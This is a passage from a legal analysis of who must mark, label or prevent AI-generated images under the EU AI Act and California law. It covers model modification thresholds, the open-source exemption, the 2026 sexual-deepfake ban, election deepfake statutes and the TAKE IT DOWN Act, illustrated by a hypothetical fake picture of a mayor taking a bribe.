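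The Commission made the threshold relative so that it treats large and small models alike. Training on the same data takes more compute for a model with more weights, so a fixed threshold would catch a modification of a large model and miss the equivalent modification of a small one. The Commission expects few modifiers to cross the threshold at present. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission does not specify whether successive modifications by the same party add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. This matters for a firm that repeatedly retrains a model, but a hobbyist would need to train 33 million adapters of the size in the example to reach the threshold.

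A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. If a company spent 4 × 10²³ operations training the 10²⁴-operation model further on news photographs, it would have to document that training but not the original training, adopt a copyright policy for the photographs and publish a summary of them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

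### Why computation is a poor guide to harm

The company with the news photographs would exceed the threshold even if its model harmed nobody, while the mayor's adapter would fall far below it. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and does not present the threshold as a measure of harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several possible triggers for regulating people who modify models. Computation is relatively easy to measure, but a threshold based on it misses changes that raise risk with little computation, such as brief fine-tuning to remove safeguards. Developers can also stop training just below the threshold.

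The one-third figure is only an indication, so a smaller modification could still count if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The mayor's adapter seems to change too little to meet that test. It lets the model draw a convincing likeness of the mayor, but that adds only one face to a model that could already draw realistic people taking envelopes of cash. The case for counting a modification would be stronger if an adapter undid a model's training against sexual requests, because it would restore a whole class of outputs.

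Some researchers have proposed tests that look more directly at a modification's effects. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg combine a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. The mayor's adapter would be more likely to count under their test because it makes a real person easier to impersonate. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing a model's answers or capabilities before and after the change, and using proxies such as computation and data. The Commission's research centre published their study, and the European Commission (2025) lists it in a series that informed the guidelines. The Commission still chose computation, largely because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

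Companies have to choose how cautious to be. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, describe two approaches in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. A company taking the conservative approach documents every adaptation. A company taking the pragmatic approach acts only when a change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or crosses the threshold. The pragmatic approach costs less, but the company may have to justify it later.

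A stricter test would do little to protect the voters in the mayor's town. It might require the fine-tuner to publish a summary of 20 photographs of the mayor and adopt a copyright policy for them, but the model rules still would not require the fine-tuner to mark pictures made with the adapter.

### Becoming the provider of a new system

Adding a small adapter can also make a company a provider under the rules for AI systems. In its Guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission describes a company that modifies a generative AI system already on the market, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of a new system and must have its marking in place by the time it puts the system into service. The original provider remains responsible for the original system.

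The Commission attaches no computation threshold to this example. A firm that sells campaign tools could take a commercial image generator, train it for 15 minutes on the mayor's face and offer the result under its own brand. That training would use millions of times less computation than the threshold for models, but the firm would probably still have to mark every picture. A firm that changed almost nothing could use Belitz's argument about thin interfaces to claim that it had not developed a distinct system.

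A company using open weights usually starts from a bare model instead of a finished system. If it builds an app on that model, it is a provider whether or not it fine-tunes the model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and puts it in a branded chatbot is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model.

Unlike these companies, a hobbyist who uploads only an adapter is outside Article 50, because the adapter is a free and open-source component of the kind the Commission excludes. An adapter sold through a Civitai bounty is no longer a free component, but it would probably still fall outside Article 50, which covers systems, because it cannot run alone. If the hobbyist also set up a web page where visitors could generate pictures of the mayor, the hobbyist would be offering a system and might have to mark its output.

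### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open-source models from part of their duties. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for firms that build on the model, and Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

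The European Commission requires the licence to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, although it can require credit to the author or redistribution on the same terms. A licence fails if it allows only non-commercial or research use, requires a separate licence for commercial use, or imposes further conditions once the number of users passes a threshold.

The provider must also not make money from access to the model. Offering it free to academics while charging businesses counts as monetisation, and so does offering it only on the provider's own site if that site carries paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access generally counts too, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. Optional paid services, such as support or a premium version, do not count if the model itself remains free to use.

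Finally, the provider must publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools needed to build it into a system.

Z-Image and Wan 2.2 meet the licence condition because Alibaba released them under Apache 2.0. FLUX.2 [dev] does not, because its free licence is non-commercial and businesses need a separate one. LTX-2.3 probably fails too, because Lightricks charges companies above a revenue limit. HunyuanVideo fails because Tencent's licence does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and it requires companies with more than 100 million monthly active users to get a separate licence. The Commission accepts reasonable, proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. A ban on sexual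 images of people without their consent might qualify, but the Commission has not published a list of acceptable terms.

The exemption can make it harder for the app builder in the mayor's case to check the developer's watermark. An exempt developer does not owe the app builder separate integration documents, and the Commission does not list watermarks in the minimum usage information.

A model with systemic risk gets none of these exemptions. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, even if anyone can download the weights. The Commission says that reducing these risks may, where appropriate, include building marks into the model. This is the only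 duty on models that might require a developer to put marks in pictures.

### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers disagree about who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the model's compliance unless the modifier places the model on the market under its own name. In CMS's reading, all duties for the model stay with the original provider. For modifications above the threshold, Slaughter and May warns in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that both the original provider and the modifier may have to comply.

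Orrick's inference is hard to apply to open weights, because a developer cannot document thousands of adapters that strangers have made from its model without telling it. The Commission's account of a model's lifecycle also counts against the inference, because it includes later training by the provider or on its behalf but treats changes by others separately. Orrick's exception would make most hobbyists providers, since they publish adapters under their own account names, but the Commission says a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. The better reading is that nobody has to document a small adapter made by someone unconnected to the developer.

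Before the Commission published its model guidelines, Barry Scannell of William Fry said in MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* that fine-tuning significantly shifts duties only if it makes the resulting application's purpose risky for health or fundamental rights. This resembles Article 25, which makes a person the provider of a high-risk system if they substantially modify one, rebrand it, or repurpose an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) likewise advises operators to anticipate changes that move a system into a stricter category. But the Commission's test for models does not depend on the application's purpose, and Endal and colleagues consider it unsettled whether Article 25's logic applies to models. Article 50's marking requirement also applies even to systems that are not high-risk.

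Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues find it unclear what someone must do if they substantially modify such a model before then, when the original provider may not yet have produced its own documentation. Simmons & Simmons suggested in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that the modified version could have the same transition period.

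### What contracts and licences can transfer

A contract between a model provider and a business customer can set what information they share, who pays which costs and which modifications the customer may make. Orrick recommends that providers require these customers to report modifications promptly, supply documentation, submit to audits, pay for updated disclosures and cover any fines that their breach causes.

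Contract terms do not usually change who holds a duty under the Act. If the app builder in the mayor's case buys watermarking from another firm and the watermark fails, the contract may let the builder recover its losses, but the builder remains responsible under the Act. The consultant can require an advertising network by contract to display the "AI-generated" notice. The European Commission suggests this as one way for deployers to keep labels visible, but the consultant remains the deployer.

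However, if a developer first supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU, including within other firms' systems, the European Commission treats whoever builds the model into a system for the EU market as the model's provider. An app builder who ignored such an exclusion could have to document a model it did not train, as well as mark the pictures, and might also breach the licence.

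Orrick's terms suit a negotiated contract better than a public download. A developer who releases weights under Apache 2.0 does not know who has them, so it cannot audit those users or ask them for reimbursement. The developer could also lose its open-source exemption if it added restrictions on modification. Black Forest Labs risks less because FLUX.2 [dev] already fails the licence condition, and its terms require filtering and allow random checks. California law requires some developers to withdraw the licence of someone who removes their watermark, but the Act does not.

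## Who must prevent sexual deepfakes under the EU ban of December 2026?

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has required the provider of an AI system to keep it from generating sexual images of real people without their consent, and has banned deployers from using any system to make them. Unlike marking, labelling and documentation, this rule is meant to prevent fakes from being made, but it covers only sexual material. A developer who publishes only weights probably has no duty under the ban. It is disputed whether someone who publishes an adapter for undressing people has one.

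The ban does not cover the picture of the mayor taking a bribe. Suppose instead that the user asks for a picture of the mayor naked.

### Why the EU added a ban

In late December 2025, the social platform X let people edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok, and users made and posted huge numbers of sexual deepfakes of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) examines what existing law could do about it. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to remove illegal content once they know of it, but it does not cover a "nudification" app that runs outside any platform. The AI Act's labelling duty does not stop people from making the images or help the victims. Providers of models with systemic risk could decide for themselves whether to treat such images as a risk.

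The European Commission was at first unconvinced by the proposed ban. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed members of the European Parliament to existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both wanted a ban. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, and put the ban in a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act.

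### What the ban covers

That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The person must consent to that particular generation, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not enough. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent and whether or not the victim is identifiable. An exception applies where national law allows the activity, for instance when police investigate crime or testers check a system's safeguards.

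The legislators explain the limits of point (ba) in recital 12. Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. The person must look realistic but the scene need not, so a lifelike picture of the mayor naked on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. Under Article 5(1b), editing a picture that is already intimate counts only if the edit exposes more or changes the sexual activity, so brightening the picture does not count.

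The ban therefore allows a picture of the mayor in a bikini. Seck and Maier made the same point about the earlier proposals, since many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, gave Soares the example of fake pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of those women would experience as a serious violation.

### The test for providers

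Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the measure is "not a strict prohibition", because it depends on a system's intended purpose and on how people use the system. A provider can break the ban in two ways under Article 5(1a)(a).

One way to breach the ban is to supply a system intended to generate the banned material. An app sold as a "clothes remover" for photographs of other people is such a system. A tool for making intimate pictures can be lawful if the people in them consent. In recital 12, the legislators expect its provider to distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proven.

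The other way applies to general tools, whose providers do not advertise nudity at all. Such a provider breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the banned output reasonably foreseeable.
- The output is reproducible, so one freak result is not enough.
- Users can get it without "significant technical modification".
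- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, check prompts, filter the output, restrict permitted uses, look for abuse, and let people report images for removal. Preventive measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

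In the mayor's case, the app builder runs the system and can use nearly all of these measures. If the app produces a naked picture of the mayor every time a user plainly asks for one, the app builder has broken the ban. If the app blocks the plain request but produces the picture when the user misspells a word, a breach depends on whether a state-of-the-art filter would have caught the misspelling, because the provider must allow for foreseeable tricks. The app builder must also respond if someone reports the trick.

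The final text is stricter on providers than some campaigners wanted. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, argued in its position paper *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers with proper safeguards should not be responsible for misuse by others or for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a system past its safeguards. Under the final text, a provider can still be responsible for an easy and predictable jailbreak.

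### The test for deployers

Whether a deployer breaks Article 5(1a)(b) depends only on their purpose. A consultant who uses the app to make a nude picture of the mayor breaks the ban, whether the app had no safeguards, the consultant got around them, or the app was built for something harmless. Someone who uses an unsafe app to draw landscapes does not break it, and neither does someone who gets a nude picture by accident.

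If the consultant assembles the system at home and loads an undressing adapter for the job, they probably break the ban both as a deployer and as the provider of a system for their own use.

It is less clear whether the ban covers private persons. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights foundation, writes that using AI to undress someone on a home computer now directly breaks the law. Article 5(1) supports this reading, since it bans "the use" of such systems without limiting whose use. But Article 5(1a)(b) prohibits use "only" where "the deployer" has the banned purpose, and a person acting in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer. The wording therefore better supports excluding such a person from the ban, which leaves them to national criminal law.

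The provider's duty matters more for that reason. If a private person tries to make a sexual deepfake with the app, the app builder still has to prevent it, but if the same person runs the model at home, there may be no provider to do so.

### What the law leaves open about open releases

An open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 5. In recitals 10 to 16, the legislators mention open-source releases only once, when they discuss what a provider must do after people get around its safeguards. The corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, given its "release and distribution strategy". The developer of a downloadable tool may therefore only have to fix its own version and warn users.

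The legislators make no such explicit allowance for preventive measures. A developer could still argue that some measures, such as monitoring for abuse, are not reasonable for software that runs on other people's computers. The recital itself suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. An authority could answer that a developer who cannot correct a model after release has all the more reason to train refusals into it beforehand.

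The recitals do not mention bare models, adapters or repositories. Both points in Article 5 concern an "AI system", and repositories generally store files that other people have placed on the market. Article 2(5), which the 2026 amendments did not change, preserves the Digital Services Act's liability rules for intermediaries (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*), so a repository that learns of illegal content must still act on it. But if an undressing adapter is not itself a prohibited system, the file may not be illegal content either. Alexandersson expects the ban to affect repositories but leaves open how many models and adapters they will remove.

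App stores and search engines are also outside the provider test when they only distribute other people's tools, but the European Commission is using the Digital Services Act to pressure them. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudification apps from spreading, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

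### Three releases under the ban

If a developer releases a general image model without an interface, the ban probably does not apply to the developer, because bare weights are not a system. Article 5(1a) lists training and architecture among the relevant features, and these are mostly the developer's work, but it refers to the training and architecture of the *system*. The legislators also wrote in recital 12 that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. The duty falls on the app builder, who must add whatever safeguards the model lacks.

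This gives app builders a reason to choose a model that already resists sexual requests, which indirectly gives model developers a reason to supply one. If a release with working code, such as FLUX.2 [dev], counted as a system, Black Forest Labs could point to its safeguards against sexual images, which are of kinds the legislators listed.

If a company supplies the same model's weights with a program that turns a user's typed request into a picture, it has supplied a system. The program's purpose is general, so the second part of the provider test applies. Stan (2026) gives evidence of the risk in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reporting that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

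If the company adds a filter that blocks nude pictures but any user can switch it off in the settings, the filter would not be adequate, because changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification. If the user has to find the filter in the source code, delete it and rebuild the program, the company has a better argument that the filter is adequate. Most cases will be somewhere in between, such as a filter that a user can disable by following an online guide and deleting one line of code. A safeguard trained into the weights would help the company in such cases, because the user could not remove it by editing the program.

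Alexandersson interprets the ban to mean that someone who fine-tunes an adapter for undressing people in images is the provider of a prohibited system, and that sharing the adapter on platforms available in the EU is illegal. But in the same article, Alexandersson says it is uncertain whether the ban covers distributing model weights. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the adapter's purpose brings it under the ban.

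There is a case for treating an undressing adapter that way, because it has no other use and anyone who already has the base model and a free interface needs only this file. Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's work on the law, described its aim as "stopping it at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and the source of such an adapter is the fine-tuner.

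On the present wording, a fine-tuner is probably outside the ban until they put their adapter into a working tool and supply that tool to others. Intended purpose matters only for an AI system, and an adapter alone is not one. A court would probably hesitate to stretch the word "system" when the fines reach €35 million. A hobbyist who shares an adapter may also not be acting commercially. If the fine-tuner runs a website that undresses people in uploaded photographs, the intended purpose is obvious.

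### Does loading an adapter count as a significant technical modification?

The company with the ready-to-use tool is most affected by whether loading an undressing adapter is a significant technical modification. If it is, the company is not responsible for what the adapter adds. Otherwise, the company needs safeguards that still work with the adapter loaded.

The legislators did not define the phrase, although they added definitions of small companies and safety components in the same Regulation. The Commission's one-third threshold for modified models does not settle the phrase's meaning either, because the ban concerns how much modification a user needs to get a forbidden picture.

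That focus on the user favours treating adapter loading as minor, since it usually takes only a download and a menu choice, with no training or programming. If the company built the menu, adapter loading is one of the tool's user-facing functions, which Article 5(1a) specifically includes. It is also foreseeable that some users will load adapters made for sexual images.

However, the forbidden capability may come entirely from an adapter made by a third party, which can also undo the model's trained refusals. AlgorithmWatch argues in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* that third parties who deliberately remove safeguards must bear the liability. If tool makers were liable for every adapter, some might remove the loading function, which people also use for drawing styles and other harmless purposes.

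The more convincing distinction is based on effort. Loading a finished adapter through a menu seems too easy to count as significant, while training a new one or rewriting the program seems to qualify. A company that offers such a menu would then need to filter the finished pictures, since that works whichever adapter produced them. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

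### Prevention compared with disclosure

Software can mark a picture without analysing its content, but to prevent sexual deepfakes it must assess the content and whether it shows a real person who has consented. Alexandersson doubts that tools can determine whether someone has consented, and expects providers to block too much to avoid fines. A provider of a general app may well find it simplest to refuse all realistic nudity.

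The duty to label deepfakes is also separate from the ban. If the consultant publishes a sexual deepfake of a performer who agreed to it, the ban does not apply, but the picture still needs a label. A sexual deepfake of the mayor made without the mayor's consent is unlawful even if it is labelled. Virkkunen, despite her earlier doubts about a ban, said when it took effect that removing content afterwards or being transparent about it "is not nearly enough".

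According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to mark output. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court.

### How clear is "reasonable and adequate"?

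Seck and Maier objected in March 2026 that the proposals did not say which safeguards would be sufficient. They argued that no safeguard can stop every forbidden image, so providers would interpret effectiveness differently. They wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they are, in enough detail for independent technologists to test the claims.

The final text partly addresses this, since recital 12 now contains the list of measures and ties their adequacy to the state of the art and to demonstrable results. In recital 14, the legislators rely on this flexible wording to defend the ban as a justified limit on free expression and on the freedom to run a business. A fixed list of filters would also become outdated quickly. Markéta Gregorová, a member of Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that most providers already have such measures and that complying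 would cost them little.

Her reply is more persuasive for large hosted services than for open releases. A company that runs its own image generator can compare its filters with those of its competitors, but there is no comparable standard yet for a tool that people download and alter. The list does not help much, because several of its measures depend on the provider being able to see what users are doing.

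The article and the recital also word the standard differently. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while under recital 12 it can be enough to "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider whose filter stops 99 requests in 100 may therefore meet the recital's standard but not the article's. The article is binding, but courts use recitals to interpret it, and neither sets a numerical threshold. Legislators also did not adopt Seck and Maier's proposal for explanations that outsiders could test, so the public may find out how good a safeguard is only after someone has got past it.

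## On whom do American laws place the duty?

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish sexual fakes and requires platforms to remove them, but Congress has left the marking and labelling of other AI media largely to the states. California requires anyone who produces a publicly accessible image generator, whether a company or a hobbyist, to mark its pictures. The state also bans some election fakes, although a federal court struck down an earlier version of that ban.

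### California's "covered provider"

California enacted its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, hosting sites and camera makers. SB 1000 rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026).

The Act places the duty to mark on a "covered provider". Until September, it defined this as a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that had more than one million monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 deleted the user threshold and left the rest of the definition unchanged.

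The million-user threshold suited websites better than open-weight models, because a developer can count visitors to its own service but not the people who run its files at home. Alibaba could not have learned from Z-Image-Turbo's download count whether the model had more than a million users. Removing the threshold solved this problem but gave small developers the same duties as the largest companies. The software blog The Build estimated that the threshold had limited the Act to about a dozen companies.

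The definition is broader than the EU's definition of a provider. It does not mention commercial activity or a name or trademark. The Act has no open-source exemption. It exempts only video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

It is less clear whether someone who publishes only weights is a covered provider. The Build, discussing a late draft of SB 1000 with the same definition, argued that anyone who uploads a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model to a public repository has produced a publicly accessible system. The Act supports this reading because it defines a hosting platform as a site that offers the "source code or model weights" of a generative AI system. It also doesn't state, as the EU does, that a model needs further components to become a system. However, the Act defines a generative AI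 system as one that "can generate" synthetic content, and weights generate nothing until a program runs them. The Build's reading seems better, since the rule for hosting platforms would otherwise apply to very little.

The argument is weaker for the mayor's adapter, which does nothing without the base model, so the fine-tuner who uploads it is probably not a covered provider. The app builder clearly is a covered provider, but someone who assembles the same parts on a home computer is not, because the public cannot access that computer.

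### What the mark must contain

A covered provider must put a "latent disclosure", meaning a machine-readable mark, in the images, video and audio that its system creates or substantially alters. Text needs no mark. The mark must convey, directly or through a link to a permanent web page:

- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the system;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

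The mark must also follow widely recognised industry standards and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The provider must offer a free tool that reads the mark or direct users to someone else's compatible tool. The second option makes the duty much cheaper for a small developer.

The Act does not require a visible label. SB 942 required providers to give users the option of adding one, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the bill's author feared that visible labels would make people assume that anything unlabeled was authentic. The Act also places no duty on the person who posts a picture, so it has no equivalent of the EU deployer.

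The provider has to do all of this only "to the extent it is technically feasible". Anyone who has the weights can delete the marking step, so no mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove. The Build argued that either the feasibility clause excuses open releases completely or publishing open weights in California is illegal.

A more moderate reading is that a developer who can feasibly publish marking code with its weights must do so, but does not break the law when a stranger deletes the code. The Act requires the mark to be hard to remove from the *content*, and a watermark in a finished picture can be hard to remove even if a programmer could have stopped the software from adding it. The phrase "to the extent" also suggests a matter of degree. A developer who publishes no marking code at all would have a much weaker defence.

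A violation costs $5,000, and for covered providers each day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. Private individuals cannot, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The mayor would therefore have to persuade one of these officials to sue.

### Open licences and downloaded copies

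When the Act first applied in August, a covered provider that licensed its system to others had to require them by contract to keep the system's marking capability. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled marking had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

These rules fit a company that sells access to a hosted model, but Apache 2.0 grants everyone a permanent, irrevocable license. Alibaba released Z-Image under Apache 2.0, so it cannot revoke the license of someone who stops marking pictures. In June 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in objecting to the revocation rule. They pointed out that people who modify and deploy a system have their own duties under the Act, and proposed that developers should only have to inform users in their documentation.

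Kühn (2026) rejected the objection on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He argued that permissive licences let distributors add terms, including one that requires marking. The GPL, a licence that requires people to share their modifications on the same terms, already ends for anyone who breaches it. He added that the widely used AI systems are not free software, and that GitHub had not named a system whose release the law would prevent.

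Kühn's last point holds for chatbots that run on a company's servers, but not for Z-Image or Wan 2.2, which people download under Apache 2.0. His first point is correct for future releases, since a developer can choose its own terms. But the developer cannot change the terms of copies it has already released, and it could lose the EU's open-source exemption if it restricts modification in new releases.

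Legislators then dropped compulsory revocation. Under the enacted text, a covered provider must notify licensees of their obligations when it grants the licence, which a developer could presumably do in the licence file. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to terminate the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee who receives a notice must repair the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General.

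This resolves most of the conflict with open licences, because a developer can send a notice without revoking anything. It does little about copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose Black Forest Labs learns a week before the election that the consultant has deleted the watermarking code from FLUX.2 [dev]. The company can take 72 hours to send the notice, and the consultant then has 96 hours to respond, so the process could take the full week. Terminating the licence would be no faster in practice, because the consultant's copy would keep working.

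The provider also has no duty to monitor or investigate its licensees. A developer who never checks for breaches will rarely know of one, so the rule mostly affects those who do, such as Black Forest Labs, which runs random checks. The Build went further and argued that someone who publishes under a permissive licence has no licensees in the relevant sense. That seems wrong, since everyone who relies on the licence is a licensee, although the developer can seldom identify them.

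### Hosting sites and large platforms

From 1 January 2027, a site that offers generative AI systems for download must not "knowingly" make available any system that does not place the required marks. The rule applies to sites of any size, from a university's file server to Hugging Face. When legislators added it in 2025, only systems with more than a million users had to place marks. SB 1000 removed that user threshold, which extended the hosting rule to nearly every image, video and voice generator on these sites without amending the rule itself.

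The Act does not define "knowingly". A site that has tested a model and found no mark in its pictures presumably knows. A site that has received a detailed complaint probably does too, but one that stores thousands of untested models probably does not. As with the licence rule, a site may therefore be safer if it examines less. The Build expected sites' lawyers to respond by adding automatic filters, blocking Californian visitors, or requiring uploaders to declare that their models comply.

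The rule covers whether pictures are marked, not what they show. It would not require the host in the mayor's case to remove the adapter, which is probably not a generative AI system. Nor would it require the host to remove a model that produces convincing fakes but marks them all.

The Act relies on large platforms to show the marks to voters. From 1 January 2027, the enacted text of AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) requires social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users to detect origin data in the content they distribute and show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made. They must not knowingly remove the data, but they can ignore data that does not follow a widely adopted standard. If the app builder marks the mayor's picture with its own private watermark, a platform need not look for it, although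 the app builder would then be breaking the Act.

### Election fakes and the First Amendment

California enacted three laws on political deepfakes in 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label them before elections, AB 2839 banned people from distributing them, and AB 2355 required disclosures on AI-altered campaign ads. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody video of presidential candidate Kamala Harris, sued. Elon Musk had reposted the video on X, and Governor Gavin Newsom had responded that such voice manipulation should be illegal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

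In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2839. The First Amendment protects even false political speech, with narrow exceptions such as defamation and fraud. AB 2839 fit neither exception, because it covered content only "reasonably likely" to cause harm and did not require anyone to have relied on the falsehood.

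The judge therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that fair elections are a compelling interest, but found that the law singled out election topics, punished fakes that harmed a candidate while allowing flattering ones, and treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than others. He also found it too vague. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his conclusion that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content".

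He struck down AB 2655 on the different ground that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and in March NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting the companies and individuals who sued.

Legislators rewrote the prohibition through AB 502 without waiting for the appeal. LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 19 September 2026, in time for the November election. GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) has the full text.

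| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Which fakes of candidates** | Those reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | Those that would be material to voters' decisions or public confidence in the election |
| **When** | From 120 days before an election | From 30 days before an election |
| **Satire** | Exempt only with a notice | Exempt with a notice, or if a reasonable person would understand it as satire |
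| **Who can sue** | Anyone who received the content, among others | The person depicted, candidates, campaign committees and election officials |

The legislators' findings mention "a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe", which is very like the mayor's picture. The law prohibits a person, committee or other entity from knowingly distributing such an image as an election communication if they know it is false or recklessly disregard the truth. It does not require payment or professional activity, so it covers a private person with a grudge as well as a consultant. It also covers a rival campaign that finds the picture and shares it knowing that it is fake. That campaign would have no duty under Article 50 in the EU.

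A label may not be enough to make the picture lawful. AB 502 explicitly exempts labelled content when candidates depict themselves or when it is satire, and it lets news broadcasters and periodicals show a fake if they make clear that it is not authentic. None of these exemptions fits the consultant's post. The consultant could still argue that a picture with "This image has been manipulated" printed across it would not appear authentic to a reasonable person, and so is not "materially deceptive". That argument is good only if the notice is large.

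The new text addresses several of the judge's objections, so California has a stronger case than it had in 2025, but it could still lose. The word "material" covers flattering fakes as well as harmful ones, and people no longer have to put a notice on an obvious joke. But the law still singles out election topics, so courts will probably apply strict scrutiny again, and it still has special rules for candidates and broadcasters.

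Courts may more readily accept rules that require companies to disclose facts about their products. A district court refused to block a separate California law that makes AI companies disclose their training data, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A duty to mark pictures is more like that law than like a ban on political speech, although the mark goes into something the user may regard as their own expression.

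### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers AI-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries", if a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic ones. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern, that the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

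Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly offer a forum for user-generated content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

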